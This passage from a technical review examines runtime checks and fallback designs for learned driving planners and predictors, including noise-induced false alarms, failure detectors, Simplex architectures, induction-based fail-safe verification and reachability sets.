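If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the variance of the numerator is (1 + 4 + 1)σ² = 6σ², because the variances of independent errors add, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient. The standard deviation of the acceleration is then √6·σ / Δt², which is 2.45 × 0.05 / 0.01 ≈ 12 m/s² for σ = 5 cm. A car driving at constant speed would appear to break the 8 m/s² limit at about half of all time steps.

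In the recordings, Baden and colleagues found accelerations of up to 202 m/s² for vehicles, about twenty times the acceleration of gravity, and up to 31 m/s² for pedestrians. By the formula above, a 1 m error in a single position is enough to produce an acceleration of 200 m/s².

Most of Argoverse 2 is much cleaner than the 5 cm example. Only 0.6% of recorded steps break the acceleration limit, and independent errors of about 1.2 cm would account for that. Real tracking errors are not independent, though. If a tracker places a car 5 cm too far left for a whole second, the error cancels out of the formula. The errors also vary in size across the dataset. The violations are concentrated in 11.9% of recordings, whereas an even spread would put them in roughly a quarter.

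Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2022), in *An Empirical Bayes Analysis of Object Trajectory Representation Models*, explain part of this unevenness. They studied the first version of Argoverse, among other datasets. A moving car records the other vehicles, and the position error changes in size and direction as the distance and angle between them change. They also use separate noise models for the recording car and the vehicles around it, because different sensors measure them. A check with one fixed limit doesn't account for these differences, so it will presumably raise more false alarms about a car 80 m away than about one 10 m away.

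Curvature violations affect about 22 of the 60 time steps in a recording that has any, compared with about 3 for acceleration violations. Slow and stationary cars are a likely reason. Curvature is the change in heading divided by the distance travelled. A car moving at 0.5 m/s covers only 5 cm per time step, so if measurement error shifts its heading by 1° (0.017 radians) in one step, the calculated curvature is 0.35 per metre and the check fails. At 10 m/s, the heading would have to change by 17° in one step to fail the check. Abouelazm and colleagues mention noticeable errors in the dataset's headings and speeds, and they list standing still among the more frequent manoeuvres, but they don't break the violations down by speed.

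This kind of noise matters less for plans, because the network computes a plan instead of measuring it, and the ego vehicle's own speed and heading are known more accurately than those of other road users. A learned forecast isn't a measurement either, but a network can copy the jitter in its training data. Whether rejecting such a forecast is a false alarm is debatable. If the silver car's forecast jitters by 2 cm around the path the car actually takes, a planner that only tests for overlapping boxes can use it safely, but one that calculates the car's braking from the same points can't. Neither paper sorts HPTR's infeasible forecasts into harmless and harmful ones, so the false alarm rate among them is unknown.

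### Smoothing, tolerances and looser limits

Engineers can reduce false alarms in several ways, and all of them let some bad trajectories through.

Smoothing is the most obvious way to reduce the effect of noise. If the check compares positions 0.5 s apart instead of 0.1 s, the same 5 cm of noise gives an acceleration standard deviation of only 0.5 m/s², because the formula squares the interval. But the longer interval can also hide an impossible jump in speed. If a forecast has the silver car go from 10 to 12 m/s between one step and the next, the acceleration calculated from neighbouring positions is 20 m/s². Calculated from positions half a second apart, it is at most 4 m/s², so the check accepts the forecast.

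A designer can also build the predictor to output smooth trajectories. *Temporally-Continuous Probabilistic Prediction using Polynomial Trajectory Parameterization* (2020) compared networks that output separate points with networks that output polynomial coefficients. Many of the separate-point trajectories had implausible lateral accelerations, while the lateral accelerations of the polynomial trajectories were distributed much more like the recorded ones.

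A check could also allow a few bad steps. Recordings that break the acceleration limit do so at about 3 of their 60 steps on average, the same number that one badly misplaced point affects. Allowing 3 bad steps would pass many of these recordings, but it would also pass many of HPTR's failed forecasts, which have only about 4 such steps on average. The jump from 10 to 12 m/s would pass too, because it takes up only one step.

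Limits have to be very loose to absorb noise. With 5 cm errors, the acceleration limit would have to rise to about 24 m/s² to cut the failure rate for steady-speed steps to 5%. A car that went from standstill to 86 km/h in one second would then pass.

The choice of limits also affects manoeuvres where noise plays no part. Abouelazm and colleagues cite Girase and colleagues for their 8 m/s² braking limit, but Girase's team allows up to 12 m/s². A forecast that the car ahead will brake at 9 m/s² therefore fails Abouelazm's check and passes Girase's. Emergency stops are the forecasts a planner most needs to keep. In bends, the two Karlsruhe papers are more lenient than Girase's because they limit only curvature, not lateral acceleration. At their maximum curvature of 0.3 per metre, lateral acceleration exceeds Girase's 10 m/s² limit at any speed above 21 km/h.

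Song and colleagues compared other predictors' forecasts with those of PRIME, their own method. They tested only curvature, arguing that speed, acceleration and turning rate can't be estimated accurately from the separate positions that most networks output. They joined the positions with smooth curves and rejected a forecast if its curvature exceeded 1/3 per metre at any point. This limit is lenient because it allows a turning radius of 3 m, while they put the tightest turn of a regular sedan at 4.5 to 6 m. The check still rejected 16.5% of the forecasts by LaneGCN, then one of the most accurate networks, and 43.5% and 86.4% of those by two simpler baselines.

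These figures come from the first version of Argoverse and cover 3 seconds instead of 6, so they aren't directly comparable to the 89.1% for HPTR. The comparison also doesn't include the recordings, so it's unclear how many of the rejections were false alarms. The Argoverse 2 table is more informative about a curvature-only test, which would reject 37.2% of HPTR's forecasts instead of 89.1%. But it would still reject 25.2% of the recordings, close to the 28.9% that fail at least one of the two tests. An acceleration-only test separates forecasts from recordings better on this dataset, rejecting 60.5% of the forecasts and 11.9% of the recordings.

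There is less evidence on false alarms for plans. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor that rejects a plan if it predicts that the car will no longer be able to complete its trip. On trajectories with no fault added, the monitor wrongly rejected 1% when it looked one step ahead, 8% at four steps and 11% at six, but only 2% at eight. The drop at eight steps may be due to chance. The reported success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting. A short look-ahead keeps false alarms rare, but in runs with faults, a monitor that looked only one or two steps ahead reacted too late.

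### Possible but wrong

Suppose the network forecasts that a stopped car will stay where it is for the next 6 seconds, but the car pulls out. The forecast passes the checks because it has no acceleration or curvature, stays on the road, and breaks no rule. No limit on motion could have caught the error, because the car could either wait or pull out and the network was wrong about which the driver intended.

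Forecasts that satisfy the feasibility limits are often inaccurate. Abouelazm et al. and Baden et al. each built a network whose forecasts cannot break the limits. All six forecasts ended more than 2 m from the road user's actual final position in 30% of scenes for the first network and 18% for the second. Song et al.'s comparison included a baseline that assumes every car will keep its speed and direction. It always passed the curvature test because a straight line has no curvature, but its forecast ended more than 2 m from the car's actual final position in 83% of scenes.

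These errors cause a collision check to pass a dangerous plan when the forecast wrongly has the silver car waiting, and to reject a good one when the forecast wrongly has the car pulling out. The check's arithmetic is correct in both cases, so adjusting its limits won't remove the mistakes.

### Flagging only the errors that affect the plan

A system can also compare a forecast with what happens next. The simplest version raises an alarm whenever another road user does something with a low forecast probability. But people often do slightly unlikely things, and most of these make no difference to the ego vehicle. If a car that was forecast to wait backs into a side street instead, the forecast was wrong, but the road is clearer than before.

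Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore measure forecast errors by their effect on the planner's cost. The cost is a number that rises as the situation gets worse. In their main experiment it is a weighted sum of seven terms, including time to collision, distance to other road users and comfort. The detector works as follows:

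1. The forecasting network draws M possible futures for each road user. The planner needs these anyway.
2. The system calculates the cost of each future at every later time step.
3. When that time step arrives, the system calculates the cost that actually occurred.
4. The detector raises an alarm if no more than n of the M predicted costs are higher than the actual one.

A forecast counts as failed if the actual cost lies in the top 5% of the predicted distribution. With M = 59 and n = 0, the detector raises an alarm only if the actual cost is at least as high as all 59 costs drawn from that distribution. A false alarm is then possible only if none of the 59 draws landed in the top 5%, which has probability 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%. In general, the probability of a false alarm is at most the sum of C(M, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)^(M − i) for i from 0 to n, where p is the chosen top share and C(M, i) is the number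 of ways to choose i of the M draws.

The bound on the probability of a miss is one minus this sum, or 95.2% in the example, which is too high to be useful. With these bounds, an engineer can guarantee few false alarms or few misses, but not both. Farid and colleagues regard this as a weakness of their proof, not of the detector, because both rates were low in practice.

They tested the detector on 2,568 forecasts made by the Trajectron++ network in 260 simulated scenes from nuPlan. They looked at plots of predicted and actual trajectories and labelled by hand which errors mattered to the ego vehicle. Only about 90 forecasts (3.5%) had such errors. The table compares four detectors at their best settings. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

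| Alarm when | False alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms among 2,478 harmless cases | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost is high compared with predicted costs | 8.4% | 7.9% | 208 | 72% |
| Time to collision is short | 17.3% | 13.7% | 429 | 85% |
| A collision is possible if the other road user tries to cause one | 23.7% | 7.2% | 587 | 88% |
| The actual movement was unlikely under the forecast | 45.9% | 24.5% | 1,137 | 94% |

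The cost-based detector performs best overall, and the one that flags any unlikely movement performs much worse. Even so, seven in ten of the cost-based detector's alarms are false because harmless cases are so common. That many false alarms is acceptable if the fallback causes little disruption, such as planning again, but probably not if it stops the car.

These numbers are also flattering, because the team chose each detector's best setting on the same data that it reports. When the team used the formula to set the detector for at most 5% false alarms, the false-alarm rate was 3.4%, but the detector missed 28.8% of the harmful errors. When the target was at most 5% misses, it missed 13.9%. The formula assumes that a harmful error puts the cost in the top 5% of predictions, but the person labelling the plots used a broader definition of harm. The best setting corresponded to roughly the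 top 35%.

The detector also can't screen a forecast before the planner uses it, because it works only once the forecast starts to fail. It then signals the planner to plan again. Some other detectors choose between two predictors before the outcome is known.

### Other grounds for an alarm

Some systems raise the same alarm whether a trajectory exceeds a motion limit, behaves unusually or disagrees with a prediction. These are different reasons for suspicion, and *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) argues for keeping them separate. A machine cannot carry out a trajectory that exceeds one of its known limits. A trajectory that changes more abruptly than anything in the training data may be fine, as in a rare emergency stop. If a trajectory contradicts a learned model of how the machine responds to commands, either the trajectory or the model is wrong.

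On PushT, a task in which a robot pushes an object across a table, Or tested scores for unusual variation and model disagreement. He took 3.2-second recordings of the robot's positions and commands and altered either the positions or the commands, for example by delaying or reordering a segment. He measured how well each score distinguished altered recordings from unaltered ones using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered recording scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

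Model disagreement reached an AUC of 0.982, while unusual variation in the positions reached only 0.592. An alarm based on the highest of several scores, including both kinds, reached 0.957, so adding the weaker signals made it worse than disagreement alone. Or suggests using the best single score for the alarm and logging the rest for diagnosis. He acknowledges that the test favoured disagreement, because each alteration changed one half of a matching pair. Two of the six kinds of alteration left the positions untouched, so a score based only on positions could not detect them. It is not yet known whether the ranking holds for driving.

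Some recent driving networks write a short explanation with each plan, for example that the car will nudge left because a trash bin is blocking part of the lane. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a monitor can detect bad plans by comparing them with these explanations. They collected 150 pairs of plans and explanations from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model by Nvidia, and first judged the explanations by hand. A third were unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't there, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match the plan.

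Mismatched plans were unsafe more often than matching ones. Seven of the 26 mismatched plans were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 that matched (3%).

The monitor uses a language model to judge whether the explanation and the plan agree. Given the plan's raw coordinates, Claude Opus 5.5 found 18 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 15 matching pairs. Bends in the road caused many of the errors. In the trash bin case, the road curved right, so the car ended up 6.6 m to the right of its original heading even though it had moved left within its lane. When Yu and colleagues added the car's distance from the centre of the lane, the same model found 21 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 matching pairs.

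As a safety check, this improved monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans and raised 18 false alarms on the 91 safe ones. A rule that sounds an alarm when another road user is within two seconds' reach flagged 4 unsafe plans and raised 33 false alarms. But about seven in ten of the monitor's alarms were again false, and it flagged only 7 of 15 unsafe plans in a separate set from hazardous scenes. People had also removed the unreliable explanations beforehand, which isn't possible in a moving car.

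Other monitors use signals from inside the planning network to detect failures. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that their high AUCs can be misleading. Plans deviate from the human driver's heading far more often in turns than on straight roads, so a monitor can score well just by recognising turns. The instruction to turn or go straight, used alone to predict these failures, reached an AUC of 0.795. Among strongly curved trajectories, where the failures are most common, every monitor performed close to chance.

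A monitor that ranks failures well still needs an alarm threshold, and a threshold set on one dataset may not hold on another. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot arms, used the common engineering practice of setting the threshold to give 5% false alarms on validation data. In the test, the false alarm rate was 26.5% for one type of monitor and 2.3% for another. In one group of tests, an alarm raised at a random moment would have come too late in about 73% of the failures that were recoverable at some point, and in at least one of those tests the monitor's timing was no better than random.

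## When does replacing a trajectory guarantee safety?

A guarantee of safety depends on when the system switches as well as on what it checks, because even an accurate alarm is useless if it comes too late for the car to stop. Engineers faced this problem long before learned planners existed, and their best-known solution is the Simplex architecture. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but is too complex to verify, with a simple baseline controller that engineers have proved safe under stated conditions. A switching rule transfers control to the baseline controller while the baseline can still keep the system safe.

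*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they can't verify and a slow one they have proved correct. The system runs the fast program first, inside a layer that lets it reorder the list but not add, change or delete items. The system then checks whether the list is in order, which takes little time. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

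A vehicle is harder to protect, because it can't take back a command it has carried out, and often nobody can tell in advance whether a command is right. Sha's rule for such systems is to predict the state a command would lead to and reject the command if the system might become unstable there. Otherwise, the rule accepts the command, even if it is poor. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

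In a car, the learned planner serves as the advanced controller and the fallback serves as the baseline. Engineers don't necessarily have to prove the baseline safe in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) relies on verification at run time instead, and planners for cars can likewise verify each fallback trajectory just before it is needed.

### An argument by induction

A car plans its path several times a second, and a proof of safety has to cover every one of these planning cycles. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, do this by induction:

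1. At the start, the car has a safe fallback. If it is parked, for example, it can stay where it is.
2. In each cycle, the system accepts a new plan only if it finds a safe fallback from the state to which the next part of the plan leads. It then stores that fallback.
3. If it finds none, the car continues with the last accepted plan and the fallback stored with it.

If the car has a safe fallback in one cycle, it also has one in the next, either the new one or the stored one. Since it starts with one, it always has one. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned planner behaves, so engineers can retrain the planner without repeating the proof. That is a large advantage over testing. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles with Safety* cites an estimate that a fleet would need to drive 440 million km to show with 95% confidence that it performs better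 than humans, and would have to start again after each major software change.

The stored fallback also protects against failures of the safety software. If the computer crashes while looking for a new fallback, the car can still follow the old one, provided it is stored in separate memory.

The proof holds only if the car remains safe after the fallback's last time step. A trajectory that avoids every collision for five seconds but ends at 50 km/h just in front of a wall does not meet this condition. Pek and Althoff require each fallback to end in an "invariably safe" state, from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. Examples include standing still in a suitable place and following another vehicle from far enough back to brake behind it.

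### One step too late

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at v = 10 m/s, can brake at a = 5 m/s², and needs δ = 0.3 s before the brakes act. Its stopping distance is

vδ + v² / (2a) = 3 + 10 = 13 m.

A broken-down lorry is blocking the lane, but the learned planner has failed to react to it and keeps planning a constant speed of 10 m/s. The system plans every 0.5 s, so the car covers 5 m per cycle.

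| Time | Gap now | Gap after the next step | Could the car still stop from there? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m | 20 m | Yes | Accept the plan |
| 0.5 s | 20 m | 15 m | Yes | Accept the plan |
| 1 s | 15 m | 10 m | No | Drive the stored fallback |

The car starts its fallback 15 m from the lorry and stops with 2 m to spare. If it switched one step later, it would have 10 m left, travel 3 m before the brakes acted, and hit the lorry at √(10² − 2·5·7) ≈ 5.5 m/s, or 20 km/h. The extra step is unacceptable because no good fallback exists at the end of it, even though it looks harmless at the moment of the decision because it leaves the car 10 m from the lorry.

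If the vehicle ahead is moving, the ego vehicle can follow more closely, because the other vehicle also needs some distance to stop. For a leader that drives at speed w and can brake at b, where b is at least as large as a, the gap must be at least

vδ + v² / (2a) − w² / (2b).

If the leader and follower both drive at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², the gap needs to be 3 m. If the leader can instead brake at 8 m/s², the gap needs to be 6.75 m. A forecast that the leader will keep its speed contains no information about how hard it can brake.

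### Planning against everything others may do

For this reason, Pek, Koschi and Althoff check fallbacks against all the positions each road user could reach, rather than a single forecast. They calculate this set using reachability analysis, which allows for measurement errors in the road user's current position and speed and for every acceleration within its limits. When the exact set is too hard to calculate, they always use a larger one.

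The sets grow quickly. Suppose the silver car is driving along the street at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s². The table shows how far it may have travelled, first without a speed limit and then with one of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h).

| After | At least | At most, no speed limit | At most, with speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6.0 m | 14 m | 12.9 m |
| 2 s | 6.3 m | 36 m | 26.8 m |
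| 3 s | 6.3 m | 66 m | 40.7 m |

Without the speed limit, the car could be anywhere on a 60 m stretch of road after three seconds. The method therefore assumes at first that other drivers stop accelerating at a set maximum speed, don't reverse in their lane, and don't move into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a driver breaks one of these traffic rules, the method drops that assumption for that driver and calculates a larger set of possible positions.

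Even with the rules, Pek and colleagues warn that the sets may eventually block the whole road, so they use two time horizons. The ordinary planner plans far ahead using the most likely behaviour of others. Only the first part of its plan and the fallback that branches off from it have to be safe against the full sets. As the car moves, new measurements shrink the sets, and many plans that looked unsafe at first turn out to be acceptable.

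Pek and Althoff start the fallback at the last point of the plan from which the car can still reach safety. Their software first tests whether braking alone would avoid all the sets. If not, it tries a swerve into the next lane. Swerving can still work when it is too late to brake. With the settings from their experiments, a car travelling at 12.5 m/s needs 23.3 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay. Moving sideways by a 3.5 m lane width at 8 m/s² takes √(2·3.5 / 8) + 0.3 ≈ 1.24 s, in which the car covers 15.4 m. The planner then calculates the smoothest fallback that fits between the sets. It solves for speed first and steering second, and this simplification cut the calculation time in three test scenarios to between 13 and 26 milliseconds.

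*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting property legal safety, which means that the automated vehicle never causes an accident, whatever others do within traffic rules. Collisions can still happen. For example, when the automated vehicle stays in its lane, the fallback planner ignores the traffic behind it because following vehicles must keep their distance. If one of them hits the automated vehicle as it brakes, the guarantee still holds.

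### Tests on the road

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one, they put a foam car in its lane and used a deliberately bad planner that picked random speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the foam car, then switched to the fallback and stopped directly in front of it. In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW changed lanes to avoid a foam pedestrian. It remained safe in all the experiments, and its highest sideways acceleration was 4.8 m/s². In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) adds that participants in user studies of an adaptive cruise control system felt safer and more comfortable when it included the safety layer.

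These experiments show that a real car can follow the fallbacks, but they provide less evidence about traffic because the obstacles were foam or simulated. To find out how often the system would intervene in traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human on a 17 km route near Munich and ran the check on the recordings. They report on the drive with the most interventions, in which the check failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations (1.6%). They examined each of the 101 by hand.

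| Reason for the intervention | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Perception was very uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly stepped onto the road | 3 | Yes |
| The model lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The solver failed to find an existing fallback | 14 | No |
| A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

More than half of the interventions were false alarms, but they were rare and short. The longest would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%. The 1.6% isn't comparable with the 7.9% of driving time for which SafetyNet's fallback was in control, because it comes from checking a human driver, while SafetyNet's figure comes from checking a neural network. The recordings also can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the extra braking.

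### When perception fails

All this assumes that the car can perceive its surroundings. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) studies vehicles that may suddenly lose this ability, for instance because a neural network can't interpret camera images in heavy rain. MPC stands for model predictive control, which plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again.

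Their system always keeps a fallback that works without the network. This requires a recovery set, a set of states in which the vehicle can stay safe using only its remaining sensors. For example, a drone that has landed in a field doesn't need a camera to avoid mid-air collisions. In each cycle, the system calculates a normal plan that uses the camera and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set without it. Both plans must begin with the same command, so that after carrying it out the vehicle can continue with either one, depending on whether the network still works.

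In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it must not land. One version kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a fallback to the far side. A second version flew normally, looked for a fallback only after the camera had failed, and came down on the road. The comparison supports the condition in step 2 of the induction, because looking for a fallback only when it is needed can be too late.

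Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays within its safety limits if the alarm comes by the first step at which the network's error exceeds a chosen bound. They can't prove that an alarm will always be on time, so this part of the guarantee is statistical. They record runs in which the true position is known. For each run with a failure, they note an anomaly score, which measures how unfamiliar the camera image was when the failure began. In later use, the monitor raises an alarm unless the current score is lower than almost all of the recorded ones. With 49 recorded failures and a tolerance of δ = 10%, it stays silent only if at least 45 of the 49 scores are higher than the current one.

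With N recorded failures, the probability that a run stays safe is at least

1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − D.

In the example, the first three terms give 1 − 0.1 − 0.02 = 88%. D measures how much the failures in use differ from the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is zero if the recordings come from the same mix of conditions and the same control system as in use, and the alarms were perfect during recording. If conditions change, D is unknown and could cancel the guarantee. The method can handle conditions that differ from the network's training data only if engineers first record failures under those conditions.

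The probability is also an average over many runs, so if snow is rare, the monitor could miss most failures in snow and still satisfy the formula. Strict targets need a lot of data. A useful monitor requires at least 20 recorded failures for a total tolerance of 5%, and at least a million for a tolerance of one in a million.

Sinha and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They had trained the network on 40,000 images of clear mornings. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs in varying weather, they did 900 test runs. The share of missed failures stayed within the bound at every setting. With a total tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have left it. However, the system can't return to normal operation after the alarm sounds.

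A car in traffic would be a harder case because the safety limits in these simulations concern the ground and the edges of the permitted area, not other vehicles. A car that can no longer detect surrounding traffic would need a fallback that it had checked, before the failure, against everything other drivers might do until the car stopped.

### What the guarantees assume

Althoff and Dolan (2014) state in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* that safety holds only for the uncertainties and behaviours included in the model. Three groups of assumptions matter most for cars.

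The vehicle has to behave as the model predicts. If the road in the lorry example is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 19.7 m to stop instead of 13 m. It would still start braking 15 m from the lorry, and would hit it at 19 km/h. Pek and colleagues allow for small deviations by calculating every position the ego vehicle might reach while trying to follow its plan. A mechanical failure is a bigger problem. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that it can invalidate the design of the original Simplex's baseline controller. On the computing side, Sha requires that faults in the unverified software can't corrupt the baseline controller or prevent it from running on time.

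Replacing a trajectory guarantees safety only if other road users stay within the limits assumed for them. Researchers choose these limits differently. Pek and Althoff assume in their experiments that other vehicles accelerate and brake at no more than 5 m/s², whereas the earlier framework uses 8 m/s². An emergency stop at 7 m/s² is legal and possible for many cars, but it would fall outside the sets computed with the 5 m/s² limit.

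Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, presents a safety layer for motorway driving that changes the learned planner's commands as little as possible while keeping a safe distance. If another driver cuts in illegally and no command satisfies all the constraints, the layer relaxes them and tries to restore a safe state as soon as possible. This is sensible, but it no longer guarantees safety. Wang also sets the reaction time to zero for simplicity, so by the formula above, two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes would need no gap.

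Finally, perception has to be correct. Pek and Althoff assume that the system detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view, and they include measurement errors in the sets. But if the software doesn't detect the lorry, it draws no set around it, and the check passes a plan that drives into the lorry.

### Does SafetyNet meet the conditions?

As described, SafetyNet doesn't meet the conditions of the induction argument, so the safety guarantee its paper refers to isn't a guarantee in this sense.

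| Condition | SafetyNet |
|---|---|
| The car accepts a plan only if a safe fallback exists from where it leads | The layer tests the plan itself and generates fallback candidates after a plan has failed |
| The car keeps a stored fallback in case it finds no new one | The paper describes none |
| The fallback avoids everything others may do | The fallback avoids their forecast positions |
| The fallback ends in a permanently safe state | An emergency stop can do so, but keeping speed doesn't |

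SafetyNet's limits on time headway and time to collision provide some margin, but they can't replace these conditions. Suppose the car from the lorry example is travelling at 15 m/s, 16 m behind a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, and plans to brake at 3 m/s² until the speeds match. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, the headway stays above 1 s and the time to collision above 3 s, so the plan would pass fairly strict limits. If the vehicle ahead instead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 6.25 m, which leaves the car 22.25 m to stop. The car needs 24.2 m, even if it keeps braking at 3 m/s² during the 0.3 s delay and then brakes at its full 5 m/s². It would stop in time if it could also brake at 8 m/s². Whether the margin is large enough therefore depends on how hard each vehicle can brake, and SafetyNet doesn't specify whether its limits account for this.

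The condition on fallbacks is also missing from more recent work. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* accepts a command if the predicted states stay acceptable for a fixed number of steps. If they don't, the car slows down and follows its lane, but the monitor never verifies that this will be safe.

Meeting the conditions wouldn't necessarily have prevented SafetyNet's failure near the dividing line, when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The sets Pek and colleagues use would have covered the change of speed. But Pek and colleagues also assume that oncoming traffic stays on its own side, so their sets would have allowed the ego vehicle to drive close to the line. The fallback couldn't provide a comfortable distance in that case, and legal safety doesn't require one.

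### Why a replaced forecast has no guarantee

The induction argument so far has been about plans. Its third step requires the car to drive the stored fallback, which the system can rely on because it controls the car. But if the system rejects a forecast for the silver car and replaces it with a handcrafted one, the silver car's driver doesn't know about the change and does whatever he or she was going to do.

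Suppose the silver car starts to cross the ego vehicle's lane when the ego vehicle is 40 m away and driving at 10 m/s. The network's forecast is impossible, so the system replaces it with one in which the silver car accelerates steadily at 2 m/s² and takes 3 s to cover the 9 m it needs to clear the lane. The ego vehicle would arrive after 4 s, so its plan to keep going passes the collision check. But the silver car's driver hesitates and stops halfway across. Pek and colleagues observe that when a plan relies on predicting a single behaviour, it is safe only if others don't deviate from the prediction.

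A set of reachable positions avoids this weakness because its validity doesn't depend on which path the driver chooses within the assumed limits. After 2.5 s, the silver car in the replacement forecast is moving at 5 m/s and has 2.75 m left to clear the lane. Braking at 8 m/s², it could stop within 1.6 m, so the set includes positions where it still blocks the lane. The ego vehicle is now 15 m away, and its stopping distance is 13 m. As with the lorry, it can't wait another half second, so it starts its fallback.

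This caution slows the ego vehicle even when braking proves unnecessary. If the silver car does clear the lane after 3 s, the ego vehicle has already lost about 1 m/s. That loss is minor for one car at one junction, but in dense traffic, where the sets of many road users overlap, the ego vehicle may often have to wait when a human driver would use the gap.

Engineers can make the sets smaller by assuming that other vehicles obey more traffic rules, but the guarantee then covers fewer situations. The largest group of false alarms in the Munich recording arose because the model lacked right-of-way rules, so the system predicted that other vehicles would turn in front of the ego vehicle when they had to wait. Adding the rules would remove most of these alarms, but the sets would no longer include the case in which the silver car pulls out without the right of way. The system would drop the assumption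 once it detected the violation, but by then the ego vehicle might already be too close to stop.

A single forecast is still useful in such a system. Pek and colleagues' long-range planner uses the most likely behaviour of others, and only the fallback has to avoid the full sets. If the forecast is wrong, the ego vehicle is still safe by the induction argument, but it brakes unnecessarily, or keeps its speed and has to brake hard later. A more accurate replacement forecast would make both kinds of braking rarer.

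## Can a vehicle fall back without stopping or losing progress?

Braking is often the safest response to a rejected plan, but a car that stops in its lane may get stuck there. At the next time step, the learned planner receives nearly the same input, so it is likely to propose nearly the same plan and have it rejected again. SafetyNet's fallback caused a milder form of this problem in simulation, where it made the car more passive.

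How much progress a vehicle loses when it falls back depends partly on what the fallback keeps from the rejected plan. Suppose the learned planner again fails to react to the broken-down lorry, and the next lane is free.

| Fallback | What it takes from the rejected plan | Likely result behind the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Nothing | The car stops and waits |
| Same path at a new speed | The path | The car stops and waits |
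| Nearest acceptable trajectory | The positions, as far as possible | The car stops just behind the lorry |
| A second planner's trajectory | Nothing | The car passes if the second planner steers round |
| A new search that excludes what failed | The reason for the rejection | The system looks for a way round |

### Filtering before choosing

A planner from the self-driving company Motional avoids replacement altogether by running the check before it chooses a plan. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three stages:

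1. A handcrafted generator produces 50 to 150 candidates. Each follows the route at a constant acceleration between −5 and 1.5 m/s².
2. A safety filter removes unsafe candidates. A candidate passes only if the car could drive its first part and still have a safe continuation.
3. A neural network scores the remaining candidates, and the car drives the best one.

The filter is therefore designed to meet the condition on safe continuations that SafetyNet doesn't meet, but its validity still depends on the assumptions about other road users.

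The network learns its scores from about 556 hours of human driving in Las Vegas. Training adjusts a reward r so that the human's trajectory τ* gets a high probability among the candidates τ:

P(τ*) = exp r(τ*) / Σ exp r(τ).

With three candidates whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the filter removes the first candidate, the second's probability rises to 73% and it becomes the top choice. The car then drives this candidate, which is chosen based on how people drive, whereas SafetyNet chooses its fallback by closeness to the failed plan.

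Phan-Minh and colleagues say their planner relies less on a fallback than SafetyNet does. That depends partly on what counts as a fallback, because a filter that removes the network's preferred candidate has much the same effect.

In replayed 10-second scenes, the planner scored 0.988 for progress and 0.001 for collisions. When the team removed time to collision from the network's inputs, the collision score rose to 0.055. If the filter was still active, as the design implies, it didn't prevent those collisions by itself. Some of them may have been artefacts of the replay, since the other cars couldn't brake for the ego vehicle. The team also drove a car on the Las Vegas Strip, in traffic with cut-ins and abrupt braking.

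This design limits the car to the trajectories the generator produces. All of these candidates return to the route, and the team left lane changes out of the training data because it mainly wanted good car-following. This planner would therefore probably wait behind the lorry too.

### Staying close to the rejected plan

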